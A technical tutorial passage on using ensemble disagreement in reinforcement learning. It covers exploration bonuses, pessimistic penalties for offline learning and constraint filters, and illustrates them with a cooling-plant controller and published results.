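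Osband and colleagues use a small chain of states, numbered −3 to 3, to show why exploration requires planning several steps ahead. The controller starts at 0 and makes three moves, each to the left or right. State −3 gives a small known reward, state 3 gives an unknown reward, and the other states give none. As an invented example, suppose the known reward is 0.1 and five ensemble members predict rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.4 at state 3. The mean prediction is 0.08 and the spread is 0.16.

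A controller that uses only the mean goes left, because 0.1 is more than 0.08. Adding a bonus for uncertainty about the immediate reward doesn't change this choice. The first move leads to −1 or 1, and every ensemble member correctly predicts zero reward for both, so the bonus is zero. Only the move from 2 to 3 has a nonzero bonus, and the controller never reaches state 2. Raising k has no effect, because it multiplies a spread of zero.

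The result changes if each member carries its own prediction back through its value function:

| First move | Members' values | μ | σ | μ + σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Right | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

With k = 1, the controller now goes right, reaches state 3 and observes the reward. All five members then learn the same number, so the bonus disappears. If the reward is 0, the controller goes left from then on.

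This works only if each member trains towards its own predictions, as in step 4. If they all used the ensemble's mean as the target, every member would learn a value of 0.08 for the first move to the right, so σ for that move would be zero and the controller would go left. Sharing targets can therefore remove the signal that drives exploration, even though the members still disagree about state 3.

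Bootstrapped DQN would reach state 3 whenever it drew the fifth member, which is about one episode in five. It has to keep that member for the whole episode. If the unknown reward were ten moves away and only one member in five favoured each move, a program that drew a new member at every step would reach the reward about once in ten million episodes.

Osband and colleagues tested this on longer chains. Redrawing the member at every step failed, as did following the majority vote, but keeping one member for each episode still worked as the chains grew. According to their lower bound, methods that explore through isolated random moves need an average of at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes to learn a chain of N states, or about 524,000 episodes for 30 states. In another test, where moves to the right succeeded only half the time, bootstrapped DQN did about as well as a leading method that had the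 full list of states, and much better than an optimistic method with near-optimal guarantees.

### Rewarding disagreement between dynamics models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five dynamics models, each on its own bootstrap sample of the data. The reward for each step is the variance of the models' next-state predictions. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximize this reward, the policy gathers new data, and the models are retrained. Because the algorithm adds up rewards over many steps, disagreement about a distant state raises the value of the first move towards it, which the one-step bonus in the chain failed to do.

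A controller can calculate the variance without knowing the true outcome, so it can do this for actions it hasn't taken. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) uses this in a method called Plan2Explore. Earlier methods rewarded a program after it had reached a surprising state, when the state was no longer new. Plan2Explore learns a model of its surroundings from camera images and trains its exploration policy entirely on predicted sequences, using the disagreement of five small networks as the reward. It then runs that policy to collect new data. After exploring without any task reward, it could use its model to learn tasks such as walking. On 20 simulated tasks, it performed almost as well as a method that had received the task reward throughout.

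Chen and colleagues object that bonuses of this kind ignore the task, so the program may explore things that have nothing to do with it. In a cooling plant, for instance, the models might disagree most about a sensor that affects neither energy use nor any limit. One answer is to add the two rewards together. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, choose the policy π with the highest value of

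$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+k\,\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\right]$$

along the path that the mean of the dynamics models predicts. With k = 0 the controller ignores uncertainty, and with a very large k it does nothing but explore.

They prove that, for a suitable k, this sum is very likely to be at least as high as the policy's true return. The *regret*, which is the total shortfall from the best policy over N episodes, grows no faster than Γ_N^(3/2)√N, where Γ_N measures how hard the dynamics are to learn. For very smooth dynamics, Γ_N grows only with powers of log N, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes a Gaussian process with well-calibrated uncertainty, and an ensemble as overconfident as the walking robot's doesn't meet that condition.

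The suitable k also depends on the horizon, because adding up the spread at each step can greatly overstate the uncertainty in the total. If ten steps each have an independent uncertainty of 0.1, their bonuses add up to k × 1, but the uncertainty in their total is only about 0.32.

The clearest test used a radio-controlled car that had to learn a parking manoeuvre with a drift and rarely received a reward. With the bonus, the car learned the manoeuvre in 20 real episodes. Without it, the same method succeeded in one of five attempts, and in the others the car learned to stay still. In simulation, the two versions performed about equally well when rewards were frequent. On most tasks with camera images, the bonus made little difference. A cooling plant measures its power use at every step, so its controller probably needs a smaller bonus than the car, which receives almost no reward until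 it has parked.

### Noise

A program that seeks out large prediction errors may end up watching a television that shows random pictures, because it can never predict the next one. A program that seeks out disagreement between the members' means is less prone to this. Suppose the outcome is a fair coin flip, scored 0 or 1. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 however many flips the program trains on. If each member trains on its own bootstrap sample of n flips, the variance between their predictions is about 0.25/n. This variance falls to about 0.025 after ten flips and 0.00025 after a thousand.

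Pathak and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, but the reward for disagreement fell almost to zero for both. In a simulated maze, the two rewards worked about equally well at first, but disagreement did better after the researchers added a television whose channel the program could change.

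They also tried rewarding the variance of the members' errors instead of the variance of their predictions, and this worked significantly worse. If one member predicts a temperature one degree too high and another predicts one degree too low, their errors are the same size even though their predictions are two degrees apart.

A robot arm then practised pushing and grasping objects. After 700 interactions, the disagreement policy touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained to seek prediction error. The two learned policies also used different training algorithms, so the difference between them may not be due to the exploration signal alone.

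Disagreement can still mislead while data are scarce. If the variance between members is about v/n, where v is the noise variance, a region with 100 times the noise variance needs 100 times as many records to reach the same σ. Until then it attracts too much exploration. For normally distributed uncertainty, one observation is expected to provide

$$\tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{v}\right)$$

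nats of information. With σ = 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, that is 0.35 nats. If the noise is ten times as large, it is only 0.005 nats, so an observation there teaches the controller about 70 times less. Using this quantity as the bonus requires a reliable estimate of v, which a faulty loss function can make far too small, as it did for the walking robot.

### The curse of diversity

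If members take turns acting, each learns mostly from data the others collected. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, found that this can do considerable harm. On 55 Atari games and four simulated robots, they trained ten members that took turns by episode and shared all their data, then compared each member with a single network that had the same capacity and total amount of data.

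Individual members did worse than the single network in most of the games and on three of the four robots. For Humanoid, a simulated human body, the gap was about 3,000 points of return when the memory held 200,000 records. Taking a majority vote of the members in the games and averaging their actions on the robots often made up the loss. In most games where the voting ensemble beat the single network, its members were significantly worse than that network when they acted alone. Much of the advantage that earlier researchers credited to better exploration therefore probably came from voting.

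To find the cause, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of networks on identical batches of data. One network acted in 90% of the episodes and the other in 10%. The second did much worse, and the gap was about as large as the one between an ensemble member and a single network. Since both learned from the same data, the difference had to come from how much of it each had produced. A likely explanation is that a network that overrates an action corrects the error by trying that action, so the error can persist if other networks do most of the acting and don't favour it.

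Variety in the data still seems useful. Ensemble members did better than the network that acted in 10% of episodes, although their data came from nine other policies instead of one. Lin and colleagues think the wider coverage of states and actions probably helped.

A larger memory closed the gap for some robots but mostly failed to in the four games where they tried it. Using fewer members or sharing layers improved the individual members but reduced the benefit of voting. Their own remedy, *cross-ensemble representation learning*, gives each network an extra output for every other member's value function. Only the main output chooses actions, but the extra outputs force the earlier layers to learn features that are useful for all ten policies. This added at most 5% more parameters to the Atari networks and cut the Humanoid gap from about 3,000 points to about 500. With voting or averaging,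 it gave the best overall results in both the games and the robot tasks.

A result from much larger simulations agrees with this. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that too much variety among policies can harm learning, and that limiting how far they differ improved learning speed and final performance.

Lin and colleagues tested ensembles whose members take turns acting, as in bootstrapped DQN. A controller that always acts on μ + kσ instead has a single policy and produces all its own data. Lin and colleagues left methods that consult several members at each step for later work, so it isn't known how much of the problem remains in those methods.

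### Adjusting the weight automatically

A fixed weight k can become unsuitable during training because the predicted values and σ both change. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of setting the weight, using simulated tasks that penalized large actions. A fixed weight did poorly. So did an earlier automatic rule that required the exploring policy to collect at least as much reward as a purely greedy one. This rule soon drove the weight to zero. Exploring for the first quarter of training and then stopping worked better, but someone had to choose the length of that phase.

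Their own rule compares the current policy with a copy that follows it slowly. Let I be the average information that the current policy expects from its actions and Ī the average for the copy. With a small step size η, the rule amounts to

$$k\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;k+\eta\,(\bar I-I)\bigr)$$

k rises if the current policy seeks less information than the copy, and falls otherwise. Nobody has to decide how much information is enough, which would differ from task to task. The method performed best overall in the paper's comparisons, and *SOMBRL*, written a year later by an overlapping team, used the same rule for its simulated tasks. One weakness is that the rule compares the policy only with its own recent past, so if exploration fades slowly, I and Ī can fall together without k rising.

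*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), which deals with electricity networks, takes a different approach. It adjusts k so that the average bonus is a set fraction ρ of the average size of the predicted return:

$$k=\rho\;\frac{\text{average }|\mu|}{\text{average }\sigma}$$

If the average return is 500, the average σ is 10 and ρ is 5%, then k is 2.5. If σ halves, k doubles, so the bonus no longer fades as the ensemble learns. The method therefore lowers ρ as training proceeds. Adding a constant to every reward also changes k, even though the best action stays the same. For a plant that always draws hundreds of kilowatts, the typical difference between competing actions would be a better scale than the total.

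### Choosing which records to replay

Once the controller has collected its data, it still has to decide which records to learn from most often. The standard method, *prioritised replay*, favours records with large prediction errors, so noise can attract it just as it attracts exploration. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, give each record the priority

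$$p=\tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{\delta^2+\sigma^2}{v}\right)$$

where δ is the difference between the training target and the ensemble's mean. Including δ helps when all the members agree on a wrong value, since σ is then zero but δ is not.

An example with five slot machines illustrates the method. The machines have the same average payout and noise between 0.1 and 2.1. Once the averages are known, the typical error on the noisiest machine is still 21 times that on the steadiest, so standard prioritised replay keeps sampling the noisiest machine's records more often. Dividing by v removes this bias. Using only the uncertainty in the numerator as the priority did not give satisfactory results in practice.

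On 57 Atari games, a ten-head ensemble with this priority had a higher median score than the same kind of ensemble with the standard priority. This comparison separates the effect of the priority from that of the ensemble, but it used only three runs per game. The method needs no additional exploratory actions, which makes it attractive for a plant where each such action uses energy.

### Choosing k and the exploration rate

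A bonus matters only if it changes the controller's choice. If action a has the highest mean and b is more uncertain, the bonus makes b the better choice when

$$k>\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sigma_b-\sigma_a}$$

In the first cooling example, action A had a score of −500 ± 5 and B had −505 ± 30, so the threshold for k is 5/25, or 0.2. With k = 0.1 the controller would never try B, and with k = 1 it would choose B whenever it explored. Engineers can calculate these thresholds for a few hundred logged states, then set k so that the bonus changes the choice about as often as they want.

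Values of k from other projects are a poor guide. Chen and colleagues used 0.1, and the cooling controller used 1. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues used 3 or 4 for the reward in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but they calculated σ from only two value functions. By the chi-squared formula for small ensembles, a two-member σ averages only 56% of the true spread, so part of their larger multiplier compensates for the smaller σ.

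Their results also show that optimism can help when a controller has constraints. One test was a maze with a short, risky path and a long, safe one. When a guard was present on the short path in 15% of episodes, a cautious method learned the long path in 60% of runs, and the optimistic method learned it in all runs. With a guard in 10% of episodes, the figures were 30% and 80%. In a simulated building with power cuts, the optimistic method also earned a higher reward, and both methods kept the average cost of the worst 5% of months within the limit.

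However, the method is optimistic about cost as well, so while exploring it subtracts the spread from the predicted cost. McCarthy and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee safe exploration. On a live plant, each exploratory action should first pass a pessimistic constraint check. (Some methods for learning under constraints treat exploration itself as a constraint, which a later section covers.)

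Engineers can set the exploration rate from the average increase in power they will accept. If an exploratory step uses 8 kW more than the best-known action and they accept an average increase of 1 kW, the controller can explore in up to one step in eight. The cooling controller's 5% would be well within that limit. Exploratory steps are more useful if they are not random. Sukhija and colleagues also describe a version that takes the action with the highest long-run information value on each exploratory step, although it requires a second value function.

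McCarthy and colleagues reduced exploration steadily to zero during training, which suits a simulator whose rules never change. A controller for a plant with ageing chillers and drifting sensors should always explore a little, because what it has learned may stop being true.

The logs usually show whether k or the rate is wrong:

| What the logs show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The bonus almost never changes the chosen action | k is too small | Raise k |
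| σ for rarely used settings stays the same for weeks | Too few exploratory steps, or the constraint check rejects them | Raise the rate, or review the rejected actions |
| The controller settles on doing nothing | The bonus is smaller than the penalty for acting | Raise k, or make the reward more frequent |
| Exploration keeps returning to the same states and σ there hardly falls | Noise | Use σ²/v instead of σ |
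| σ falls but the objective doesn't improve | The controller is exploring things that don't affect the task | Lower k, or use the spread of predicted value |
| Single members do much worse than their vote | Members learn mostly from one another's data | Use fewer members, or add outputs for the other members' values |

A falling σ is a good sign only if the errors on newly collected records also fall, because the members may be converging on the same wrong prediction.

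## Subtracting the spread from predicted value

When a controller that explores overrates an action, it tries the action and corrects its prediction. A controller that learns only from recorded data can't do this, and because it picks the action with the highest predicted value, ordinary overestimates lead it to choose bad actions. Subtracting kσ from each prediction helps, but how much depends on where in the calculation it is subtracted.

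### Why unfamiliar actions look too good

Suppose one familiar action has a true value of 100, which the ensemble predicts exactly. Ten unfamiliar actions each have a true value of 95, and their predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of those ten predictions is about 110 on average, so a controller that maximises μ usually picks an unfamiliar action. The predicted value of that action is on average about 10 higher than the familiar action's, although its true value is 5 lower.

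Training can multiply the error, because the maximum in the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) also favours overrated actions, as *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If this adds an excess b at every state, the excess B in the learned value satisfies B = γ(B + b), which gives

$$B=\frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}$$

With b = 10 and γ = 0.9, the learned values are 90 too high. New experience would reveal the error, but training on a fixed log provides none. The cooling controller's training avoids this build-up, but its search still favours actions that prediction errors make look better than they are.

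The controller can instead maximise μ − kσ, with σ = 10 for the unfamiliar actions and 0 for the familiar one. With k = 2, the best unfamiliar score falls from about 110 to 90, so the controller picks the familiar action. With k = 1, the score falls to about 100, and the controller is about equally likely to pick the familiar action or an unfamiliar one. A wider search needs a larger k, because the highest of 100,000 independent errors averages about 4.4 standard deviations. Shared errors lower that average, but k = 1 is still a small penalty for a search of that size.

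If the true value Q of every action lies within kσ of μ, the loss has a simple bound. Let â be the action the controller chooses and a* the best one. Then

$$Q(\hat a)\;\ge\;\mu(\hat a)-k\sigma(\hat a)\;\ge\;\mu(a^*)-k\sigma(a^*)\;\ge\;Q(a^*)-2k\sigma(a^*)$$

The controller loses at most 2kσ(a*), so the data have to cover the good actions but not all the bad ones. However, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the controller avoids poorly covered actions even when their true value is high.

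### A penalty on the reward

A controller with a learned dynamics model can subtract the penalty from the reward at each imagined step. *MOPO* (2020) trains a policy on a mixture of recorded and imagined steps, with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-k\,u(s,a)$$

where r̂ is the predicted reward and u is the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts for the next state. Strictly, this u measures predicted noise and not disagreement. Researchers have read such penalties as aleatoric, epistemic or both, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025).

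*MOReL* (2020) uses a threshold instead. It divides states and actions into known and unknown, and an unknown action sends the imagined run into a permanent HALT state with a reward of −κ. In practice, an action is unknown if the largest distance between two members' predictions exceeds a threshold, as *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes. In the first temperature example, the largest distance was 0.4°F for the familiar action and 4.5°F for the unfamiliar one, so a threshold of 2°F would separate them. But an action just over the threshold gets the same penalty as one far beyond it.

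MOPO extends a method that has no penalty but did surprisingly well on recorded data, so the learned model accounts for some of MOPO's success. The penalty can also limit a controller's performance. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the data contain expert behaviour.

### A penalty on the value

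Without a dynamics model, the controller can penalise the value function directly. It can use μ − kσ, or it can take the lowest prediction of any member, as in SAC-N, a method that An and others published in 2021. If the members' predictions are normally distributed, the lowest of M is on average

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min_m Q_m\bigr]=\mu-c(M)\,\sigma$$

where c is about 0.56 for two members, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 2.34 for 64. Taking the minimum thus makes the number of members act as the margin multiplier, and an engineer who adds members for a better estimate of uncertainty also makes the controller more cautious. With μ − kσ, the two choices are separate.

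Either penalty can be applied when the policy chooses an action or earlier, in the ensemble members' training targets. Most ensemble methods up to 2022 applied it in the training targets and gave every member the same pessimistic target.

### How a penalty becomes a bonus

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, showed that a shared pessimistic target can raise the values it is supposed to lower. They compared two targets for member m, where a′ is the action the policy would take in the next state s′:

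$$\text{independent: } y_m=r+\gamma\,Q_m(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{shared: } y=r+\gamma\bigl[\mu(s',a')-\sigma(s',a')\bigr]$$

In both cases the policy then maximises μ − σ.

The difference comes from how networks generalise. Training fits the ensemble members to targets at recorded state-action pairs, but computing the next target requires predictions at the next pair (s′, a′), which the log may not contain. In very wide networks, a fixed matrix C describes how the targets affect these predictions. Its entry C_pq is the change in the prediction for next pair p when the target for recorded pair q rises by 1. Some entries can be negative, just as raising the left of two points lowers the straight line through them beyond the right point.

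Let d be the part of each member's prediction that remains from its random starting weights. After many rounds of training, the amounts subtracted from the mean are

$$\text{independent: }\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Bd)^2\bigr]}\qquad\qquad \text{shared: } B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[d^2\bigr]}\qquad\qquad B=1+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\dots$$

The matrix B carries effects back through the steps of the recorded data. With independent targets, B carries back each member's random part separately, and the spread is calculated afterward. This spread is the square root of an average of squares, so it can't be negative. With shared targets, the spread is calculated first and then carried back, so a negative entry in B can turn the penalty into a bonus.

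Suppose γ = 0.8 and the random part has a standard deviation of 0.1 at next pair 1 and 1 at next pair 2. Suppose also that raising the target for recorded pair 2 by 1 lowers the prediction for next pair 1 by 1, and that the targets have no other effect on the predictions.

With shared targets, the penalty of 1 at next pair 2 lowers the target for recorded pair 2 by 0.8, which raises the prediction for next pair 1 by 0.8. Subtracting next pair 1's own spread of 0.1 leaves its value 0.7 higher than it would be without pessimism. With independent targets, the members' different predictions for pair 2 also spread their predictions for pair 1, so the penalty for pair 1 is √(0.1² + 0.8²), or about 0.81.

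To see how often this happens, Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated linear value functions with random data. Each data set had five episodes of five steps, with 30 numbers describing the state and 30 the action. In 221 of 1,000 simulations, at least one of the 25 pairs of next state and action received a bonus, so the share of all pairs with values that were too high could be lower than 22%.

Shared targets can also appear to work well, so one good plot does not prove that the design is safe. In another test, 64 small networks estimated the value of a policy that moved steadily right along a line, with no data from the middle third. Independent targets gave wide uncertainty inside the gap and to its left, where the policy still had to cross it, and little to its right. Shared targets gave a similar lower bound.

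Independent targets guarantee only that the penalised value is no higher than the ensemble mean. If the mean is far above the true value and σ is small, the penalised value will still be too high.

### Results on walking robots and mazes

MSG, a method from Ghasemipour and colleagues, trains separate networks on independent targets and a policy that maximises μ − kσ, usually with k = 4 or 8. On standard data sets from simulated walking robots, it did about as well as the best earlier methods. An ensemble of 64 networks did no better there than one of four.

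In the harder maze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk from one corner to another, with a reward only at the goal. The log contains runs along arbitrary paths, so the controller has to join pieces of different runs. The table compares MSG with the published scores of CQL, which lowers the value of actions outside the data, and IQL, which learns values only from recorded actions. Higher scores are better.

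| Maze and data set | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 members | MSG, 64 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, "play" | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

MSG's settings were the best of eight combinations for each maze, which somewhat inflates its results. The comparison with shared targets is better controlled because the programs differed in only two lines of code. Both shared-target versions, one using the mean minus the spread and the other using the minimum, failed completely on these mazes with both four and 64 ensemble members.

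With four ensemble members on the walking robots, the shared minimum matched MSG, but shared mean minus spread did worse than a single network. With 64 members, the shared minimum became much worse on 7 of 12 data sets, while MSG stayed about the same. A plausible reason for the shared minimum's decline is that c(M) grew from 1.03 to 2.34.

MSG sometimes needed a second penalty, borrowed from CQL, which lowers the value of the policy's actions relative to recorded ones. This penalty helped when the data came only from an expert, or when small deviations could make a robot fall. A log with no poor actions gives the ensemble members little basis for predicting low values for such actions. Logs from a rule-based cooling controller are similarly narrow, so subtracting σ alone may not be enough.

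### Cheaper ensembles

Training 64 separate networks ran at 11% of the speed of one. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tried three cheaper designs:

- *multi-head* ensembles, the shared-trunk design
- *multi-input* ensembles, which run several members through one network at once
- *batch* ensembles, which share most weights but rescale them for each member

The multi-head version with 64 members ran at 88% of the speed of one network and eight times as fast as the separate networks. Batch ensembles did best of the three on the walking robots. All three failed on the mazes with most settings, at both ensemble sizes.

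Using four separate networks is a better way to save compute than using 64 ensemble members that share weights. The four networks ran at 64% of the speed of one network, more than twice as fast as CQL in the same tests, and beat the published CQL and IQL scores on all four mazes in the table. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a newer ensemble with shared weights that penalises unfamiliar actions selectively. The mazes would be a good test for it, because earlier designs that saved compute looked adequate until they were tested there.

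### Recent penalties

Research since then has mostly changed how the penalty measures or scales uncertainty. *UNIQ* builds on IQL, in which the parameter τ sets whether a state's value reflects its average recorded action (τ = 0.5) or one of its best (τ near 1). UNIQ applies a conformal scaling, dividing the spread of three value networks by the 90th percentile of their held-out errors. It lowers τ where the result is large, and can also subtract κσ from the targets. Over nine data sets from walking robots, UNIQ scored 85.2 on average and IQL 81.6. EDAC, which trains a large ensemble and pushes its members to differ, scored 92.9 but needed an estimated ten times as much memory.

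The evidence that the scaled spread produced UNIQ's gain is weak. In tests on four data sets with one run each, the full method averaged 59.4, while a version with a single ensemble member, whose spread is always zero, averaged 59.1. Removing the conformal scaling lowered the average only from 48.0 to 45.2 when κ was 1 in both versions. On one data set, the full method scored 59.3 in these tests but 101.6 in the main results, so the two sets of runs probably differed in some other way.

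*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) addresses a different fault in SAC-N, which takes the lowest prediction for each action separately and can therefore produce a set of values that no single member predicts. Suppose one member predicts values of 10 and 0 for two actions, and another predicts 0 and 10. SAC-N assigns 0 to both actions, although choosing between them with equal probability has an expected value of 5 under either member's predictions.

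Their method, ERSAC, treats the values of all the actions in a state as one vector and takes the worst case over a set of plausible vectors. If the set is an ellipsoid around the mean vector **μ**, with covariance matrix Σ and radius k, the worst-case value of a policy with action probabilities π is

$$\pi^{\top}\boldsymbol\mu-k\sqrt{\pi^{\top}\Sigma\,\pi}$$

This formula subtracts k times the ensemble members' spread in the policy's average value from the mean. In the example, the members agree on that average, so the penalty is zero. For a controller that always takes one definite action, the formula reduces to μ − kσ, so a cooling controller would gain little from using it instead of μ − kσ when exploiting.

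ERSAC's advantage was largest with little data. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the ellipsoid version scored 97 and SAC-N scored 69 with 1,000 recorded steps. With 100,000 steps, they scored 104 and 98. On a simpler balancing task, both reached 100 with 100,000 steps. An ellipsoid covering 90% of the members' predictions usually did slightly better than one covering all of them, probably because it reduced the influence of a single outlying member.

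Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, add a direct penalty called Ensemble Std. (A *critic* is a value function that trains a policy.) All the critics learn from

$$y=r+\gamma\bigl[\min_m Q_m(s',a')-\alpha\,\sigma(s',a')\bigr]$$

For two critics, the minimum is exactly μ − σ, so the bracket equals μ − (1 + α)σ. TD3 takes the minimum of two critics, so it already has k = 1, and an α of 0.2 raises k to 1.2.

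In tests that allowed new data to be collected, average returns on six simulated robots with α = 0.2 were 18.5% higher than with TD3 and 18.8% higher than with SAC, another standard method. For recorded data, the baseline was TD3+BC, which also imitates the logged actions. The best α improved on TD3+BC by 11.8% with data from random policies, 4.3% with data from medium policies and 6.5% with data from expert policies.

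These averages are less reliable than they look. One robot, Ant, contributed about 11 of the 18.5 points, and its baseline score was 3,800 with a standard deviation of 4,100 over five runs. The scores are also averages of each run's best result, which isn't available to someone who has to choose a controller before using it.

UNIQ, ERSAC and Ensemble Std all use pessimistic shared targets, and their main comparisons omit both independent targets and the mazes. Their gains show that shared targets can work on many tasks, but do not resolve the 2022 objection. Independent targets are the safer default for a new controller with a long horizon.

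### What too much pessimism looks like

A pessimistic controller can fail without doing anything alarming, by repeating what the log already contains or by avoiding the task. The policy that learned to end every imagined episode at once, in the tests of legged-robot simulators, is an extreme case. The ablation of *UNIQ* shows a sharp drop as κ rises:

| κ | Hopper, varied data | Hopper, medium data | Walker, medium data |
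|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1 | 45.4 | 82.5 |
| 0.5 | 47.5 | 47.7 | 77.4 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 54.9 | 77.4 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 50.1 | 69.8 |

The same robot needed κ = 1 with one data set and κ = 0 with another, although each figure comes from a single run. The final method therefore sets κ separately for each data set and uses 0 for the varied hopper data.

In the four-action cooling example, predicted power was 300 ± 5 kW for action A and 285 ± 12 kW for action B. If only k, the multiplier on the spread in predicted power, changes, the controller prefers A once k exceeds 15/7, or about 2.1, and gives up an expected saving of 15 kW. If the old rules would also have chosen A, the new controller runs safely but saves no power compared with them.

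A k that suits one design can be badly wrong for another, because penalties subtracted at every step add up faster than the uncertainty in the total, as exploration bonuses do. If each step has an independent uncertainty of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, shared targets with k = 1 subtract a total of 0.1/(1 − γ) = 10, but the spread with independent targets is 0.1/√(1 − γ²), or about 0.7. Independent targets with k = 8 would therefore subtract less than shared targets with k = 1. Penalties on the reward add up as they do in shared targets.

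### Choosing k without a trial run

Many published results depend on trying several settings in the simulator and keeping the best, but an engineer with a working plant may not be allowed any trials. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov on papers that don't report their simulator trials. That work showed that each algorithm's performance changes with the number of trials allowed.

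If the networks predict a measured outcome over a short horizon, as in the cooling controller, held-out errors can be used to set k as described earlier. A long-run value is harder to check because the log contains returns from the old policy, not the new one.

One substitute is the value that the trained networks predict for their own policy. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) used many different settings to train controllers that decide how long to hold buses at stops. The average predicted value at the end of training had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the actual returns. This makes it useful for discarding settings under which the controller failed to learn, but not for choosing reliably between two good ones.

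If this score includes the penalty, it can't be used to compare different values of k, because a smaller k raises the score of any policy. The candidates need to be scored on the same measure. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses the dynamics model and its uncertainty estimate from the recorded data alone, then uses the model's predicted values to choose the policy's settings, even for methods that don't otherwise use a dynamics model. However, the model is unreliable where the recorded data has gaps, and a policy can still score well by exploiting the model's errors.

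Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest starting with strong pessimism (k = 4 or 8 in their design), adjusting the penalty on unrecorded actions, and only then lowering k. On a plant, an engineer could train controllers with several values of k and run a few hundred logged states through each. Values at which the controller almost always repeats the old rules are too large. The largest remaining value is a cautious choice for the first day of operation, and measurements from that day can then justify a smaller one. The limits on temperature and other readings need their own multiplier, because a value of k that suits the energy prediction may be far too small for them.

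## Rejecting actions that might break a constraint

The constraint check is a single inequality, μ + kσ ≤ u, but engineers have to decide what the networks predict, how far ahead they predict, how large k should be, and what the controller does when no action passes.

### Setting up the check

The networks should predict the quantity that the limit applies to. The water has to stay at or below 45°F throughout the period, so that quantity is the highest reading. If an action produced readings of 46, 43 and 43°F, a check on their average of 44°F would accept the action even though the first reading exceeds the limit.

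A controller that plans with an ensemble of dynamics models should find each member's highest predicted temperature before averaging across members. Suppose the limit is 45°F, and one member predicts 45.4°F after five minutes and 44.0°F after ten, while another predicts the reverse. Averaging the two paths first gives 44.7°F at both times, so the controller misses a breach that both members predict.

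The horizon should run at least until the controller can undo the action. At the cooling plant, a new flow rate takes effect within about five minutes, but a chiller that is turned off must stay off for two hours. A longer horizon isn't necessarily safer, because the outcome then depends more on later actions, and the networks predict outcomes as if those actions will resemble the logged ones.

At each decision, the controller discards every candidate that fails any constraint and picks the best of the rest, as the cooling controller did. If none remain, it hands control to the fallback controller and should record which constraints the candidates failed.

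### Filters and penalties

A penalty for each degree above the limit still allows the controller to exceed the limit. In the four-action example, action C exceeds the limit by 0.3°F once the spread is added, and its pessimistic power is 286 kW, compared with 297 kW for B. A controller with a penalty below about 37 kW per degree would therefore choose C. Many learning methods raise the penalty during training while violations exceed the allowed level, but a large enough power saving can still outweigh it in a particular decision.

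A filter rejects any action that fails the constraint check, however much energy it would save. Engineers settle the trade-off between safety and energy use in advance when they choose k, since a larger k rules out more low-energy actions.

In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise between the two. A trained policy proposes actions, and an ensemble compares each action's predicted future cost with the remaining cost budget. Their soft filter multiplies an action's chance of selection by e^(−x), where x is the amount by which its predicted cost exceeds that budget. They prefer the soft filter because a small prediction error near a hard threshold can flip an action between safe and unsafe. The soft and hard filters performed about equally in most of their five tests. For HalfCheetah, the running robot,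 the hard filter gave a higher return but also a higher cost.

The soft filter is less suitable for a physical limit because its strictness depends on the units. An excess of 0.3°F would reduce an action's weight by 26%, but the same excess measured in degrees Celsius would reduce it by 15%.

### What a given k buys

The most favourable case is one in which the truth behaves like one more ensemble member, drawn independently from the same normal distribution as the members' predictions. For an action exactly at the boundary, where μ + kσ = u, the probability of staying within the limit is then

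$$\Pr(\text{safe})=F_{M-1}\!\left(\frac{k}{\sqrt{1+1/M}}\right)$$

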